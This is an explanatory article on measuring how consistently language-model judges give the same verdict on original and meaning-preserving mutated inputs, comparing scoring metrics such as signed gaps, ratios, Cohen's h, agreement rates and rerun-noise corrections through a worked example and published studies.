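# Scoring the consistency of language-model judges on original and mutated inputs

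## What is compared when a judge sees an original and its mutant many times?

A language-model judge is a large language model that is given an instruction and a piece of text or code, often produced by another model, and returns a verdict on it. To score a judge's consistency, testers compare its verdicts on an original input with its verdicts on a mutant, a version rewritten in a way that should not change the verdict. Because verdicts can vary between calls even on the same input, testers run the judge many times on each version and compare how often it returns a given verdict.

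Judges have spread because human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that score, rank or classify the outputs of other AI systems in place of human annotators. A safety benchmark may use a judge to decide whether an agent (a model that takes actions on a user's behalf) broke a rule, and a coding benchmark may use one to decide whether a program meets the task's requirements. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) defines a judge partly by its answer format, a label from a small fixed set. The label can be YES or NO (is this statement accurate?), a rating from 1 to 5 (how well does this summary hold together?), or a choice between A and B (which response is better?). Some set-ups allow a tie or use a longer scale.

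A judge in this role should measure content. Renaming a variable does not change what a program computes, so it cannot change whether the program is correct. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that if two research teams word the same question differently and get different verdicts from the same judge, they have partly measured their own phrasing. Researchers usually check a judge by its average agreement with human raters. This can miss the problem because verdicts on individual items may flip in both directions without changing the average.

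### Metamorphic testing and the word "mutant"

Comparing two versions also avoids the need for a known correct verdict, which is often unavailable. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. They call any means of telling whether a program's output is correct a "test oracle", and many programs have no practical oracle. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed deriving a second input from the first and checking a relation that must hold between the two outputs.

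One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network whose links run both ways. On a large network, it is hard to confirm that a reported distance is the shortest. But the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester swaps the endpoints and runs the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault, but if they match, it may still be wrong by the same amount in both directions.

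The technique is called metamorphic testing, and the required link between outputs is called a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a system that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" should get the same label, and the tester can check this without knowing which label is right. But whether a rewrite counts as equivalent depends on what the judge has to decide. On a ten-point scale of enthusiasm, the same two sentences should get different scores.

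The term "mutant" comes from mutation testing, in which engineers plant small faults in a program to find out whether its tests catch them. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing `if(x==y)` to `if(x!=y)`. Each altered program is a mutant, and a test that detects the change "kills" it. Some edits leave the program's behaviour intact, so no test can kill the resulting mutants. The paper cites estimates that these "equivalent mutants" make up between 4% and 39% of all mutants in real-world development, and it studies ways to filter them out, because engineers want mutants that behave differently from the original. A consistency test of a judge has nearly the opposite aim, so only equivalent mutants are useful for it.

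Research on language models uses "mutant" in both senses. Li and Shin (2024), in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, made edits such as changing "and" to "or" in correct programs, then asked two GPT models whether the code still matched its description. The models were supposed to change their answer for a mutant, and Li and Shin tried to avoid equivalent mutants. Chua, Lwin and Soremekun (2026), in *MuCoCo*, a test of models that write and analyse code, use the word only for programs that differ in form but have the same meaning. The second sense matters for a judge's consistency, because a mutant must call for the same verdict as its original. The original and one of its mutants make a pair. Someone has to check that the two are equivalent, since no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

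### Where the rewriting acts

The rewriting can change the item that the judge evaluates. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) replaced variable names such as `total_sum` with random strings such as `zhVMfD` and asked judges whether the program was correct. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes a similar edit that turns a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop. For written answers, Dev and colleagues used paraphrases, extra blank lines and indentation, and longer or shorter versions with the same facts.

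A mutation can also change the instruction and leave the item being judged the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues, for example, pair "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" with "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The judge assesses the same statement under both instructions.

The last place a mutation can be made is the policy or rubric, which defines what counts as good work or as a violation. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant*, studied judges that label an agent's recorded actions safe or unsafe under a written policy. One clause reads "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." Its mutant reads "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified."

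These are worth keeping apart because a changed verdict has a different cause in each. If renaming variables changes the verdict, the judge is responding to surface features that the author of the code controls. If rewording the instruction changes it, the result depends on wording chosen by whoever runs the evaluation. Rubrics need more care because they define the correct verdict. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" changes the rule, and a judge ought to respond to that change.

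The work needed to check equivalence also differs. Weng and colleagues had three annotators compare rewritten policies with the original on six points, including the strength of the obligation, the set of exceptions and the burden of proof. They kept a rewrite as equivalent only if all three annotators found every point preserved. Instructions are easier to inspect than mutated items, because many items share an instruction, while a mutated item is usually a new text. The 880 items in *JudgeSense* use just forty instruction pairs.

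### Why one run per version is not enough

In the shortest-route example, a single mismatch is conclusive because the program always gives the same output for the same input. A language-model judge can give different outputs for the same input because it usually draws each next word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities. Zheng and colleagues note that outputs can vary even under settings that always select the most probable continuation, because of software and hardware details. A verdict is therefore one sample of those the judge might give.

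Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge*, measured how much verdicts vary by asking two small OpenAI models which of two answers was better, fifty times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the most common verdict on their question. The rate varied widely between questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all fifty times on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. But on one reasoning question, 56% of GPT-4.1-mini's runs differed from its most common verdict, which was possible only because the models could also declare a tie.

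These figures probably overstate the noise in ordinary use. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, and the order of the two answers varied at random between runs, so order may explain some of the variation. Still, larger and newer models also give inconsistent verdicts. When Weng and colleagues repeated identical prompts to GPT-5.6-sol with the randomness setting at zero, the verdicts disagreed in 6.3% of comparisons.

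Suppose a tester fixes the judge, its settings and its whole input, and chooses one verdict to count. Each independent call is a run, and a run that returns the counted verdict is a success. The original has a success probability p, the share of successes that an endless series of runs would approach. The mutant has its own success probability, q. Each run works like the toss of a weighted coin, which is how Weng and colleagues model a verdict. For a judge that behaves this way, the metamorphic relation must be that the two probabilities are equal (p = q), not that two outputs match.

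The tester cannot observe p or q directly, so they are estimated from n runs on each version. If s runs succeed on the original and m succeed on the mutant, s/n estimates p and m/n estimates q. These estimates vary by chance. If p is 0.8, ten runs produce exactly eight successes only about 30% of the time. A version with a success probability of 0.6 produces eight or more successes in ten runs about one time in six.

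With a single run the problem is much worse, because the count can only be 0 or 1. A version that succeeds 55% of the time and one that always succeeds will often both get a count of 1. When one run on the original disagrees with one run on the mutant, the cause may be the rewriting or ordinary variation between runs. Testers therefore have to subtract the disagreement that reruns of an unchanged input would show.

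The runs on the two versions are separate calls. The third run on the original has no special connection with the third run on the mutant, so shuffling either series loses no information. For a single pair, the evidence consists of s, m and n.

### Correct verdicts and fixed labels

A "success" can mean a correct verdict or a fixed label such as "yes", so anyone reporting success counts has to specify which. Counting a fixed label preserves the main attraction of metamorphic testing because, unlike counting correct verdicts, it doesn't require an answer key.

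For a yes/no verdict on a single pair, it matters little whether we count correct verdicts or "yes" verdicts. Either the two counts are the same, or every success under one is a failure under the other, so that s becomes n − s and m becomes n − m. If a judge approves an incorrect program in all ten runs, both before and after someone renames its variables, counting correct verdicts gives 0 and 0, while counting "yes" verdicts gives 10 and 10. The counts match either way, so the judge is perfectly consistent even though it is always wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues openly accept this and give the top score of 1.0 to a judge that errs identically under both wordings, because they treat correctness as a separate question.

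The choice between comparing accuracy and comparing approvals matters more across many pairs. When Moon and colleagues renamed the variables in Python programs, the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 64.2% to 73.0% on correct programs and fell from 80.7% to 69.0% on incorrect ones. Accuracy on correct programs is the same as the approval rate, so approvals of these programs rose by the same amount, while approvals of incorrect programs rose from 19.3% to 31.0%. Comparing approvals therefore shows a general shift towards approval, which appears in the accuracy figures as a gain on correct programs and a loss on incorrect ones.

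When verdicts can take more than two values, counting correct ones can miss a change. Suppose experts rate a summary 3 out of 5, and a judge gives the original a 2 in every run and the mutant a 4 in every run. The count of correct verdicts is 0 for both, although the verdict changed every time. Chua and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests of code models by treating two wrong outputs as consistent only when they are wrong in the same way. A tester working with ratings can instead count the runs that meet a stated condition, such as a rating of 4 or more. Runs that return no readable verdict need a separate rule.

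### A worked example

Suppose a judge answers "yes" or "no" to whether a program is correct. It evaluates five programs, A to E, and a mutant of each in which only the variable names differ. All five programs are correct, so the number of correct verdicts equals the number of "yes" verdicts. The judge evaluates each version ten times, and every run gives a readable verdict.

| Pair | Successes on the original (s) | Successes on the mutant (m) |
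|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 8 |

In pair A, the judge is right every time, and renaming the variables makes no visible difference. The judge is just as consistent in pair B, but it rejects a correct program in all twenty runs.

Pair C also has equal counts, but here the judge approves each version half the time. The renaming has no visible effect on the approval rate, but any single verdict on this program is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Someone who ran the judge once on each version could easily have seen a "yes" and a "no" and attributed the difference to the variable names.

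In pair D the approvals drop from eight to four, and a majority vote over the ten runs would change from acceptance to rejection. Pair E has the same counts in reverse, so the judge does better on the mutant. A tester who cares about accuracy would worry about D and might welcome E, but the two are equally troubling for a tester who only wants to know whether variable names affect the verdict. With only ten runs, chance may explain some of the shift in D and E, and the equal counts in C do not establish that p and q are equal.

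## Which scores can be computed from the two success counts?

A tester who runs a judge ten times on the original input and ten times on the mutated one gets two success counts, which can be combined in several ways. Kumar and Mishra (2025) surveyed the field in *Robustness in Large Language Models* and found no unified metrics, so two papers that both report "consistency" may have calculated different things.

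The table applies seven scores to the five programs of the worked example, where every success is both a "yes" and a correct verdict.

| Score | A (10, 10) | B (0, 0) | C (5, 5) | D (8, 4) | E (4, 8) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Closeness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| Ratio | 1 | undefined | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 without B |
| Cohen's h, ignoring sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
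| One-run agreement | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.676 |
| Both runs correct | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.378 |
| Every run correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

A signed gap or Cohen's h of 0 means no change, while 1 is the best result for the other scores. Most of the published versions come from studies of models that solve tasks, such as answering questions or writing code, rather than models that judge. The arithmetic is the same for judges because each run also ends in a success or a failure.

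### Gaps and ratios between success rates

The signed gap, (s − m)/n, estimates p − q, the amount by which the rewriting lowers the success rate. Pair D has a gap of 0.4 and pair E a gap of −0.4, so a tester can see that renaming the variables hurt the judge on the first program and helped it on the second. These two gaps cancel, so the mean over the five pairs is 0, the same as for a judge that the renaming never affected.

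In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of short Python programs, first on the original inputs and then on ten altered inputs per program. They define Robust Drop as the accuracy on altered inputs minus the accuracy on original inputs, so a loss is negative. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.12% to 79.61%, a Robust Drop of −19.52 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 0.25 points.

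Each of these altered inputs has its own correct output, so they are not mutants in the sense needed for a judge. Spiess and colleagues also rewrote the programs without changing what they compute. When they replaced the variable names with common but irrelevant ones, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.24% to 75.75%. They report these results as average accuracies, which give the net loss but not how many programs changed from success to failure and how many from failure to success.

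Published gaps also differ in what they subtract. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on the original question with its average accuracy over all wordings, including the original. This makes the difference smaller than the gap between the original and its paraphrases. With a single paraphrase it is half as large, so the difference for pair D would be 0.2 instead of 0.4.

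Closeness is 1 − |s − m|/n. It measures how near the two success rates are and ignores the direction of any change. D and E both score 0.6, and the mean is 0.84. Pair C scores 1 even though each of its verdicts is a coin toss. Closeness also ignores the starting count, so a fall from ten successes to eight and a fall from two to none both score 0.8, although the judge loses all its successes in the second case.

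Dividing the smaller count by the larger, min(s, m)/max(s, m), separates those two cases. The ratio is the share of the higher success rate that remains on the version with fewer successes. The fall from ten to eight scores 0.8, and the fall from two to none scores 0. D and E both score 0.5.

The ratio for pair B is 0/0, so the mean depends on how the tester handles it. The mean is 0.75 if the tester drops B, 0.80 if 0/0 counts as perfect consistency, and 0.60 if it counts as failure. The judge's verdicts are identical in all three cases, so anyone who reports a mean ratio has to state which rule they used.

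Ratios can also mislead when they are defined. Success counts of 1 and 2 give a ratio of 0.5, as do counts of 5 and 10, although the first pair differs by one run and the second by five. The ratio also depends on which verdict is counted as a success. Suppose a judge runs ten times on each input and says "yes" nine times on the original and ten times on the mutant. The ratio is 0.9 if "yes" verdicts are counted, but 0 if "no" verdicts are counted, because there is one "no" on the original and none on the mutant. Closeness is 0.9 whichever verdict is counted.

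Many published ratios divide by the original's score even when the rewritten versions score higher. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) uses "relative degradation", the loss in performance divided by the original performance, which for a single pair is (s − m)/s. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, criticise the same formula under the name "performance drop rate". A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a drop of 0.875, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7, so a few large improvements can dominate an average. The formula is also undefined when the original scores zero and the rewritten versions do not.

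The asymmetry appears even in the small example. The judge approved 27 of 50 runs on the originals and 27 of 50 on the mutants. But D has a drop of 0.5 and E a drop of −1, so if the other three pairs count as 0, the mean drop is −0.1, which looks like a 10% improvement.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) caps the ratio at 1. Its prompt-robustness score for agents is the accuracy on paraphrased prompts divided by the accuracy on the original prompts, or 1 if the result is larger. The cap is reasonable for someone who worries only about losses, but it hides improvements from someone who wants to know whether wording matters. Pair E would score 1 even though the judge's success rate doubled.

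### Cohen's h

Ackerman and colleagues proposed replacing the performance drop rate with Cohen's h, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions. In the notation used here, with angles in radians, it is

h = 2 arcsin √(m/n) − 2 arcsin √(s/n).

For pair D, the original's rate of 0.8 becomes about 2.21 and the mutant's rate of 0.4 becomes about 1.37, so h is about −0.84, which is negative because the rate fell. For pair E, h is about +0.84. The score is defined for every pair of rates, including 0 and 0, and ranges from −π to π. Ackerman and colleagues also divide it by π to get a scale from −1 to 1. By the usual rules of thumb, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so both D and E show a large effect.

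Success rates near 0 or 1 vary less from sample to sample than rates near one half, so a given difference is easier to detect at the ends of the scale. The arcsine transformation stretches the ends to reflect this. A fall from 100% to 80% gives an h more than twice as large as a fall from 80% to 60%.

With only ten runs, the stretching can make a single stray verdict look important. A change from ten successes to nine gives an h of 0.64, a medium effect, while a change from five to four gives 0.20. Yet a judge that succeeds 95% of the time on both versions will produce one count of ten and one of nine in about 38% of comparisons. The stretching may also be unwanted if each wrong verdict does the same harm, because losing one success in ten then matters equally at either point on the scale.

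Cohen's h also has a standard error, √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of observations in the two groups. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their internal representations, uses it to compute a 95% interval of h ± 1.96 standard errors. With ten runs per version, the interval for pair D runs from about −0.03 to 1.72 if we ignore the minus sign of h. This interval barely includes zero, so the "large" effect is still compatible with no effect.

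Keeping or dropping the sign matters as much for h as for the plain gap. Ackerman and colleagues tested seven models on questions and statements with typos, changed capitals, paraphrases and similar edits. On a set of factual questions, Mixtral's accuracy fell only from 0.39 to 0.36. The average h, divided by π, was −0.04 with signs and 0.16 without them, because many answers changed in each direction. The unsigned figure needs some care because the models answered each original question only once, so its score was always 0 or 1, where h is most sensitive.

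### Agreement between single verdicts

In practice, people often call a judge once and act on the verdict, so they may care less about success rates than about whether two individual verdicts would match. If one run on the original and one run on the mutant are independent, the chance that they agree is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The first term is the chance of two successes and the second is the chance of two failures. A tester can estimate the agreement by substituting s/n for p and m/n for q, which is the same as comparing every run on the original with every run on the mutant. Of the 100 comparisons in pair D, both verdicts are "yes" in 8 × 4 = 32 and "no" in 2 × 6 = 12, so the agreement is 0.44. The mean agreement over the five pairs is 0.676, so the flip rate is 0.324.

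Pair C has a closeness of 1 because the judge approves both versions at the same rate, half the time. Its one-run agreement is only 0.5 because single verdicts on the two versions match half the time, like two fair coin flips. Two runs on the unchanged original would also agree about half the time, so one-run agreement needs the correction for rerun disagreement.

Without that correction, agreement can rank pairs in the wrong order. If the judge approves each version six times out of ten, the agreement is 0.52. If it approves the original ten times and the mutant six times, the agreement rises to 0.60, even though the renaming appears to reduce approvals by four. If it approves one version five times out of ten, the agreement is 0.5 regardless of how often it approves the other.

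One solution is to report noise and sensitivity to wording separately, as Rabanser and colleagues do. Besides their capped ratio, they give each task an "outcome consistency" of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate over repeated runs of that task. It is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Pair C would get 0 for outcome consistency and 1 for the ratio, which describes the results much better than a single score of 0.5.

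*MuCoCo*, the test of code models by Chua and colleagues, measures agreement using one output for each version of a task. It runs the same tests on a model's outputs for an original coding task and its mutant, and counts the pair as inconsistent if the test results differ. Across seven models, 14.82% of about 148,000 pairs were inconsistent, with rates ranging from 2.92% for GPT-5 to 21.22% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers set randomness to zero where the model allowed it, but acknowledge that some variation between runs may remain. These flip rates therefore include an unknown amount of disagreement that could also occur when rerunning the same input.

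The *MuCoCo* result cannot be computed from two success counts. In about 55% of the inconsistent pairs, one output was correct and the other was not. In nearly all the rest, both outputs were wrong but in different ways, a difference that does not show up in a count of correct outputs. For generated programs, Chua and colleagues also measure the share of individual tests on which the two outputs differ. In their example, one program passes the first and third of three tests and the other passes the second and third. They differ on the first two tests, so the share is 2/3, although each program passes two tests.

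When an item has many rewritten versions, agreement can be measured across all of them. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) calculates the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a prompt lead to the same label. It warns that a model can score well by giving everything the same label, so it also reports task performance. The warning applies to every score covered so far, because a judge that approves all programs, good or bad, would look perfectly consistent.

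### Scores that include correctness

The judge is always right on pair A and always wrong on pair B, so comparing the two pairs shows which scores depend on correctness. The signed gap, closeness, Cohen's h and one-run agreement each give both pairs the same value. The ratio does too, if 0/0 counts as 1. The last two scores in the table give 1 to A and 0 to B.

The simpler of these is pq, the chance that one run on the original and one on the mutant are both correct. Its mean on the example is 0.378. It is useful to someone who needs a judge to be right on both versions, but it measures consistency poorly. A judge with six correct verdicts on each version gets 0.36, while one that drops from ten to five gets 0.50. A low value may come from inconsistency or inaccuracy, and pq alone can't distinguish the two. It also requires an answer key, since counting "yes" verdicts instead would give a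 high score to a judge that reliably approves bad code.

A stricter version gives a pair 1 if every run on both sides is correct (s = m = n) and 0 otherwise. Only pair A passes, so the score is one in five. A pair with ten and nine correct verdicts would fail, as pair B does. If all twenty verdicts only have to be the same, whether or not they are correct, pair B also passes and the score rises to two in five.

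Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, use the form that ignores correctness. They gave nine models each question in 24 configurations, which varied the wording, the worked examples in the prompt, the randomness setting and other details. They counted a question as robust only if all 24 of a model's answers were equivalent. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, 81% to 94% of the questions were robust. Only 33% to 54% would have been robust if the same number of errors had fallen at random across questions and configurations, so the errors were evidently concentrated on a few reviews.

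Spiess and colleagues do require correctness in their Program-level Strict Robustness, the share of programs for which a model predicts the right output on all ten altered inputs. GPT-5.2 was right on 79.61% of the altered inputs, but it got all ten right for only 56.14% of programs. The strict score can also distinguish models with similar average accuracy. Two smaller models, Nemotron 7B and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, were right on 43.26% and 41.81% of the altered inputs, but their strict scores were 4.39% and 16.81% because Qwen's correct predictions were more clustered on the same programs.

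Tests of code-writing models have used strict scores for some years. In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025), a model passes a problem in the worst case only if it solves all five altered versions of the prompt, with one attempt at each. That study follows *ReCode* (2022), which used the names Robust Pass and Robust Drop.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) applies the all-runs rule to repeated runs of an unchanged question. The benchmark has 100 brainteasers, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Tang defines consistency as the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all ten runs. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the highest accuracy, 80.3%, and a consistency of 74.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 with extended thinking were almost equally accurate (74.3% and 74.0%), but their consistency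 was 58.0% and 64.0%. Since the question never changes, these gaps come from variation between runs, not from rewriting.

The number of runs is also inconsistent. *BrainBench* reports 241 correct answers out of 300 for the best model, which for 100 questions means three runs each, not ten. The number of runs matters because an all-runs score is harder to pass with more runs. A judge that is right 95% of the time on both versions has a 74% chance of being right in all six runs with three per version, but only a 36% chance of being right in all twenty with ten per version. All-runs scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same number of runs.

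### Fixing the number of runs that must succeed

Testers can avoid this problem by fixing a number k and estimating the chance that k runs all succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on tasks such as customer service, introduced this measure as pass^k. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. When k equals n, the measure is the same as the all-runs rule. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on business software, runs each task five times and reports pass^5, which is the share of tasks that the agent solved in all five runs.

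Raising the observed success rate to the power k overstates the chance that k different runs all succeed. Take the original in pair D, with eight successes in ten runs, and let k be 2. Squaring 0.8 gives 0.64. Choosing two different runs gives 8/10 × 7/9, or about 0.62, because after one success is picked, only seven of the remaining nine runs are successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that squaring allows the same run to count twice, and that reusing an old run is not the same as making a new one. One-run agreement and pq need no such adjustment, since they take one run from each version.

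For a pair, the tester can multiply the estimate for the original by the estimate for the mutant. The product is the estimate of pq when k = 1 and the all-runs score when k = n, so the two correctness scores in the table are this product at the smallest and largest values of k. In the running example, the mean falls from 0.378 at k = 1 to 0.243 at k = 2 and 0.20 at k = 10. Studies with ten and twenty runs per version can both report the value at k = 2, and the extra runs make the estimate more precise without making the test harder.

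## How much disagreement would appear if the mutation changed nothing?

Suppose a judge approves a program with probability 0.8, and renaming the variables leaves that probability unchanged. If a tester calls the judge once on each version, the original gets a "yes" and the mutant a "no" with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The reverse is equally likely, so the verdicts differ in 32% of comparisons even though the renaming has no effect on the judge.

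The rerun disagreement is the share of comparisons in which two runs on the identical input give different verdicts. For a version with success probability p, it is 2p(1 − p). It is 0 for a judge that always gives the same verdict, 18% at p = 0.9 and 50% at p = 0.5. Weng and colleagues call it jitter and subtract it from the flip rate to get the excess flip rate. For the harmless renaming above, the excess is 0.32 − 0.32 = 0.

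The correction can matter a lot. When Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning, GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts, but its verdicts also differed in 6.8% of comparisons between reruns with the unchanged policy.

### Which version to rerun

A tester can rerun the original, the mutant or both, and the choice changes what the excess measures. The flip rate for a pair is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which multiplies out to

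p + q − 2pq.

If the tester reruns both versions, the baseline is the average of 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), which is

p + q − p² − q².

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)².

The excess then equals the squared gap between the two success probabilities. It is zero only when the probabilities are equal, and it is the same whichever version succeeds more often. Because the gap is squared, a gap of 0.4 gives an excess of 0.16, but a gap of 0.1 gives only 0.01.

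If the tester reruns only the original, the baseline is 2p − 2p², and the subtraction gives

(p + q − 2pq) − (2p − 2p²) = (q − p) − 2p(q − p) = (q − p)(1 − 2p).

This version can miss a real shift. If p = 0.5 and q = 1, the renaming has changed a 50/50 verdict into a certain one, but the excess is 0.5 × 0 = 0, because a 50/50 verdict disagrees with any other verdict half the time.

The excess can also be negative. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the flip rate is 0.42 and the rerun disagreement of the original is 0.48, so the excess is −0.06. The renaming has made the judge's verdicts vary less between runs, and the verdicts on the mutant match those on the original more often than the original's verdicts match each other. The large shift from p to q therefore looks like extra stability. Across many pairs, such negative values can cancel positive ones.

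The two versions also have different scales. If the original always succeeds and the mutant succeeds 90% of the time, rerunning only the original gives an excess of 0.1, while rerunning both gives 0.01. Two studies can therefore report different excess flip rates for the same behaviour. Weng and colleagues reran only the original policy. Bellibatlu and colleagues called each judge twice with each of two wordings, the smallest design that gives the squared gap.

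### Estimating the squared gap from a few runs

The tester doesn't know p and q, so the squared gap between them has to be estimated from the success counts. The obvious estimate, (s/n − m/n)², is too large on average because squaring makes chance differences in either direction positive, so they cannot cancel. If p and q are both 0.5 and the tester runs each version ten times, the true squared gap is 0, but the estimate averages 0.05, which is the square of a gap of about 0.22.

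Oesterheld ran into this problem while testing whether judges that rate reworded texts consistently are also more competent. His solution is to subtract the estimated sampling variance of the two averages. If X and Y are the scores a judge gives to the two versions, the correction is (Var(X) + Var(Y))/n. The tester estimates the two variances from the runs themselves, which requires at least two runs on each version. For verdicts counted as 1 or 0, the corrected estimate is

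(s/n − m/n)² − [(s/n)(1 − s/n) + (m/n)(1 − m/n)]/(n − 1).

For pair D of the worked example, with counts of 8 and 4, the estimate is 0.16 − (0.16 + 0.24)/9, or about 0.116. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true squared gap.

The same number also equals the average agreement within the two versions minus the agreement between them. Agreement within a version is the share of all pairs of different runs that agree. Agreement between versions is the share of pairs that agree when one run comes from the original and the other from the mutant. The table shows this calculation for the five programs.

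| Pair | Uncorrected squared gap | Rerun agreement, original | Rerun agreement, mutant | Cross-version agreement | Corrected squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 10) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C (5, 5) | 0 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.5 | −0.056 |
| D (8, 4) | 0.16 | 0.644 | 0.467 | 0.44 | 0.116 |
| E (4, 8) | 0.16 | 0.467 | 0.644 | 0.44 | 0.116 |
| Mean | 0.064 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.676 | 0.035 |

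The uncorrected mean is 0.064. The corrected mean is 0.035, which equals the rerun agreement of 0.711 minus the cross-version agreement of 0.676. The flip rate is 0.324 and the rerun disagreement is 0.289, so we'd expect nearly nine-tenths of the flips in the example just from rerunning the judge on unchanged programs.

D and E also show the problem with rerunning only the original. The excess would be 0.644 − 0.44 = 0.204 for D and 0.467 − 0.44 = 0.027 for E, even though the renaming changes the count by four runs in both.

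Pair C has a negative estimate even though a squared gap cannot be negative. Five of the ten runs on the original are successes, and so are five of the ten on the mutant. If we pick one run on the original, four of the other nine match it, so the rerun agreement is 4/9. Five of the ten mutant runs match it, so the cross-version agreement is higher, at 5/10. The two success counts happened to be equal, but two sets of ten coin tosses usually differ. In other sets of runs, the counts for a pair like C will sometimes differ by enough to make the estimate positive. When the true gap is zero, an unbiased estimate must sometimes be negative to average zero.

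For this reason, a tester shouldn't replace negative estimates with zero before averaging. Doing so for pair C would raise the mean from 0.035 to 0.046, and with many noisy pairs it would produce an apparent effect where none exists. Weng and colleagues do set negative values to zero in their summary score, but only after pooling all the items, so that no judge can score better than a perfectly stable one.

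Oesterheld used the squared gap instead of the absolute gap because he doubts that an unbiased estimate of the absolute gap exists. Closeness, which is based on the absolute gap, has the same problem as the uncorrected square. If a judge decides by a fair coin toss on both versions, closeness averages about 0.82 after ten runs on each, even though the mutation changed nothing.

### When the judge barely agrees with itself

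Bellibatlu and colleagues report the same kind of subtraction with the sign reversed. Their difference score is the agreement between two wordings of an instruction minus the agreement between repeats of the same wording, so a negative score means rewording reduces agreement. With more than two labels, the expected loss of agreement for an item is half the sum of the squared differences between each label's two probabilities. With two labels, this is (p − q)² again.

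Two of their results show how hard the score can be to interpret. Both come from rating the coherence of 250 summaries on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Judge | Agreement across wordings | Agreement between repeats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `llama3-8b` | 0.668 | 1.000 | −0.332 |
| `deepseek-v4-flash-ds` | 0.628 | 0.630 | −0.002 |

With a new wording, `llama3-8b` changes 33% of its ratings and `deepseek-v4-flash-ds` changes 37%. The wording explains all of the changes for `llama3-8b`, which never changed a rating when the wording stayed the same. `deepseek-v4-flash-ds` changed its ratings almost as often with the same wording, so its consistency score is close to perfect even though its individual ratings are much less reproducible than those of `llama3-8b`.

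The results also don't rule out an influence of wording on `deepseek-v4-flash-ds`, because the 95% interval for its difference runs from −0.062 to 0.060. If the new wording moved a quarter of the judge's runs on every summary from one rating to another, the loss would be 0.25², or about 0.062. If a judge with no random variation changed its rating on a quarter of the summaries, the loss would be 0.25. The average movement is the same in both cases, but squaring makes the loss four times smaller when the movement is spread evenly over all the summaries.

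Noise can also shrink the excess. Suppose rewording reverses which of two verdicts a judge prefers. If the judge always returns its preferred verdict, then p = 1, q = 0 and the excess is 1. If it does so only 60% of the time, then p = 0.6, q = 0.4 and the excess is 0.04. The subtraction is correct in both cases, but it measures how far the probabilities moved under the settings in use, so the excess may be small even when rewording strongly affects the judge's preference.

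Bellibatlu and colleagues saw something similar when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, software that sent the model items in batches of fifty and didn't let the researchers control randomness. On the coherence task, agreement between repeats fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and agreement across wordings from 0.792 to 0.560. The loss, which is the difference between the two, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, so the judge's score improved even though its ratings became less reproducible. A baseline measured in one set-up shouldn't be used to correct flips measured in another.

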